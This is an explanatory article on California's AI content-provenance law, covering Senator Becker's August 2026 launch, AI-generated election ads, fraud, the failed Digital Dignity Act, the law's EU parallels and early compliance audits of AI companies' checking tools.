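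This makes the interoperability clause the most important part of SB 1000, since a platform can't show a notice if it can't read the content's marking. It also means that visible labels are coming back, applied by platforms instead of AI companies, and the binary signal may come back with them. Platforms will be able to show more than two answers, because they must also identify content recorded by a camera or phone. But device makers have until 2028 to start embedding that information, and until then most genuine photographs will probably have no provenance data, like fakes that have lost their markings. Neither Becker nor the staff of the two privacy committees cited a study of how people interpret a missing label, so the Legislature had little evidence for its assumption that viewers would interpret a missing platform notice more cautiously than a missing caption.

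## Elections, fraud and California's example: the August 2026 launch

The Act's first requirements took effect on Sunday 2 August 2026, and Becker held a news conference at the Capitol in Sacramento the next day. According to Piedmont Exedra, he compared the hidden marking to a "nutrition list" of a piece of content's ingredients. Eddan Katz, head of policy at the digital content verification start-up Encypher, appeared with him. KALW's *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California* (2026) quotes Katz describing a "tamper-proof nutrition label" that was "cryptographically sealed so it can't be faked".

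The comparison to an ingredient list suits one of Senator Josh Becker's aims. The list doesn't tell shoppers whether to eat the food, and Becker said in his press release that the goal "isn't to tell people what to believe" but to give them better information for deciding whom to trust. A mark, or the lack of one, doesn't show whether a picture is misleading. But Katz claimed too much, because the Act doesn't require a cryptographic seal, and a seal doesn't stop anyone from deleting the record.

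Becker called the launch "the beginning of a quiet revolution" and predicted that most people "won't notice dramatic changes overnight". This was a safe prediction, since nobody yet had to show viewers anything. His office was less careful when it promised that consumers could in many cases find out "who created" a file, because the required marking names the company rather than the user.

A few days earlier, Becker had told Local News Matters that the problem "hit me in the face" three years before, when he learned about deepfake scams and election misinformation. He also said embedded data would be harder to fake than a visible mark, which people can add to real content or remove from AI content.

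### Elections

Becker's office tied the launch to the 2026 election. It warned that deepfakes and synthetic audio could impersonate candidates, public officials or election workers, and that voters would find it harder to recognise authentic information. But it conceded that transparency alone "cannot prevent election misinformation or fraud", and presented the law as another tool for voters and journalists.

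Before the midterm elections on 3 November, campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 per cent of the ads. The true total may be higher, because the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks such advertising, called its own October count "almost certainly" low given how hard AI is to detect, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). If people who study these ads can't always detect AI, most voters probably can't either, which supports Becker's premise. Many of the ads don't disclose their use of AI, according to Franz and Ridout (2026) in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*.

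Even so, an attack ad differs from an anonymous forgery. One ad that Xinhua described showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, with the slogan "Clinton Lover. Trump Hater." Few viewers would need a checking tool to tell that it was fake. Another showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America", which a hostile viewer might well believe. Provenance data could help there, but someone who sees the ad on television has no file to check.

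It is unclear whether the ads worked. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race in Texas. His victory is weak evidence by itself, because a candidate can lose votes to a fake and still win, but it does count against the more alarming predictions. Becker made the narrower claim that fakes make it harder for voters to know what is real, which can be true even if no result changed. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported a related worry among experts that voters would begin to doubt genuine material.

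The claim about election workers has less evidence behind it. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, says that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it related to AI. But he meant conspiracy theories that AI helps to support, not fake recordings of officials. A conspiracy theory can spread as text, which the Act doesn't cover.

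The Act could do little for ordinary voters in the November 2026 midterms, because large platforms don't have to show them the markings until 1 January 2027, eight weeks after the vote. The Legislature set that date in 2025, so it was clear from the start that the platform duties would begin too late for the election.

Some voters would have asked a chatbot about a suspicious picture, and would probably have got a poor answer. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even files they had made themselves. The Act requires a company to offer a checking tool, but its chatbot doesn't have to be one. The Act also doesn't restrict what an image generator will make. In October, Ahmed and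 Doyle repeated the centre's spring disinformation tests on six generators and found real safety improvements at only one company (*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026).

Platforms had promised to label AI content voluntarily, and two audits tested how well they did. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that it had published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own AI tools. Indicator's March 2026 follow-up, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, covered more than 200 new images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, each labelling 67 per cent, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105.

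Some of these failures occurred because Meta's AI tool recorded an image's origin in a metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube didn't read, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. OpenAI and Google used C2PA data instead. Others occurred because platforms used the data internally without displaying them. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms do this.

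The platform duties that begin in January address both problems. Stephen Sharp Queener, a researcher at Starling Lab, wrote that these duties, if enforced, would "no doubt have a larger effect" than those on AI companies, according to KQED. The audits measured voluntary labelling, so they aren't a basis for predicting how platforms will behave under a legal duty. But they show how little voters could rely on platform labels in the year of the election that Becker's release cited.

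### Fraud

Becker's office also warned in the release that AI makes it easier for scammers to clone voices, impersonate loved ones and send sophisticated phishing messages. It wrote that older adults are especially vulnerable to "these scams" and that the scams cost Americans over $1 billion a year, but it gave no source for the figure. It is also unclear whether the figure covers only scams that use AI or all scams of these types, and whether the victims are older people or Americans in general. The figure therefore can't show how much fraud the Act might prevent.

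The Act is also poorly suited to the scams on the list. Phishing usually arrives as text, which the Act does not require to be marked. A cloned voice on the telephone is as hard to check as the Biden robocall was, and the caller presses the victim to act before thinking. Markings could help more with a fake video that circulates for weeks, such as an invented celebrity endorsement of an investment, because a journalist or a bank could check it and warn others.

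### The Digital Dignity Act

Becker had already proposed something stronger than disclosure. In February 2026 he introduced SB 1142, the Digital Dignity Act, which covered digital replicas, or realistic AI imitations of real people. *Senator Becker Introduces Digital Dignity Act to Protect Californians*, from his office, quotes him as saying the bill would give Californians "real protections and real remedies" against deepfakes. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Digital Dignity Act* (2026), the bill as it stood in April would have required large platforms that also offer generative AI to let people revoke access to replicas of themselves. Platforms would have had to set up a way to report unlawful replicas, and people who distributed them would have faced greater liability. Becker told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the penalty would be $5,000 per incident if the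 victim won a defamation suit.

At a hearing on 6 April, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), he explained why he wanted the bill. His first example was that people had used Grok, the AI system of Elon Musk's social network X, to make pornographic images of real women and children. He then described the video-call fraud in which an employee of Arup, a British engineering company, transferred $25 million. Alan Kyle had cited the same case in 2024 to argue against SB 942.

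Disclosure solves the problem in neither example, for the reasons Kyle had given, though Becker didn't tell the committee that disclosure had failed. SB 1142 suited the Grok case much better than the Arup fraud. X ran both the generator and the network, so a duty to remove images would have fallen on a company that could act. A larger civil penalty would hardly have deterred the Arup fraudsters, and the money had gone by the time anyone could report the replicas.

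Aiden Downey of the Computer and Communications Industry Association told the hearing that the bill would lead platforms to remove lawful parody and news to avoid liability, especially with only 48 hours to act. The committee's chair, Christopher Cabaldon, asked how a platform could verify in that time that a complaint came from the real person, when anyone able to fake Becker's face could probably also obtain his personal details. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which sponsored the bill, replied that the clock would start only after a court had found the claim valid. This answered much of both objections, but victims would still need a lawyer to get the court finding, and Jaisimha had just complained that they spend thousands of dollars on lawyers to get a fake taken down.

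Two committees passed the bill without a vote against it. The Senate Appropriations Committee then placed it on its suspense file, where it holds bills with significant costs for a later decision, and on 14 May kept it there, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1142* (2026). The bill went no further. Part of its purpose survived in SB 1111, a bill by Senator Angelique Ashby that became law on 30 September. It clarifies that false impersonation includes using a digital replica to impersonate someone for the purposes of certain crimes, as GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026) explains. The law may help prosecute fraudsters if the police can find them.

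### California as an example to others

In May 2024 Senator Josh Becker's office described SB 942 as "setting a precedent for other states and jurisdictions to follow". By August 2026 Becker was presenting California as acting in place of the federal government, "in the absence of federal leadership". He went further in a television interview, saying, "This is now a global standard really because of my bill" (Maxwell, 2026, *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images*).

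Becker gave two reasons for California to go first. He told the San Mateo Daily Journal that the state had "the heft with our economy" and that many of the companies were there. He expanded on the second reason in the television interview, saying that he represented "most of Silicon Valley" and so had a responsibility to regulate the industry. The size of California's economy is the stronger reason, because the Act covers any generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state, wherever its maker has its headquarters. A company that moved to Texas would still be covered unless it gave up its Californian users.

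The best evidence of influence abroad comes from the European Union, where a Code of Practice sets out how AI providers can meet the marking duty in the EU's AI Act. Three chairs of the working group on marking and detection, Kalina Bontcheva, Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess, said in Becker's August release that California's law had played "an instrumental role" in helping them define and negotiate the rules. They had no obvious reason to flatter Becker, but press releases usually include praise, and they didn't say which rules they meant. They may have meant the free checking tool, since companies that signed the relevant part of the code agreed to build one.

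But European law also influenced California's. Becker told legislators in June 2024 that his bill was in line with the EU's AI Act, and JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* treated California's law as an instance of the "Brussels effect", the spread of European rules to other places. The two laws share a start date because AB 853 moved California's to August, while Europe kept the date it already had, as HaystackID's *California’s AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe’s Article 50* records. Local News Matters reported instead that the EU had delayed its law to match California's. Europe did give systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. "Global standard" is a fair description of where the two sets of rules may be heading, but "because of my bill" leaves out the European law that came first.

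Becker's claim about other states is easier to support. Washington has passed House Bill 1170, which has similar requirements. Oscar Gonzalez of Compliance Week reported that they would start in January and that Oregon and New York were expected to follow. But according to CITED, Washington's law includes the visible labels that California has since dropped, so a company that serves both states may have to keep offering a label that Becker now considers misleading.

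In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that sought to limit state regulation of AI, and Becker told the San Mateo Daily Journal that he expected "a fight from the Trump administration". An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the Act took effect on schedule eight months later. Becker also said that some companies had publicly asked Congress to regulate them while knowing that it probably wouldn't. If he is right, state laws are likely to be the only binding rules those companies face in the United States for some time.

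### Compliance so far

Meta and Google did not respond when a reporter asked, the day after the law took effect, whether they were complying, according to Piedmont Exedra. The first systematic test came later that month in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Indicator worked with WITNESS to examine thirteen companies whose traffic appeared to exceed the Act's threshold of a million monthly users. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney and the audio company ElevenLabs.

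Seven of the thirteen companies didn't appear to have a dedicated public checking tool, although the law had just made one compulsory. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own system. The second result is more worrying for Becker's argument, because the Act requires a company's tool to recognise only that company's output. A voter who checks an image with the correct company's tool and gets no result may still be looking at that company's fake.

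The test took place within weeks of the deadline, and some companies may have caught up since. SB 1000 now lets companies rely on someone else's tool, so some of the seven may no longer need to build their own, but the amended law doesn't excuse a tool that misses the company's markings.

Becker told Local News Matters that enforcement would be key, but large companies would have little to fear from the penalties if officials count violations by the day. At $5,000 a day, a company with no tool from 2 August until SB 1000 took effect would owe just under $300,000. Google or Meta would probably care more about a public finding that they had broken the law than about the money.
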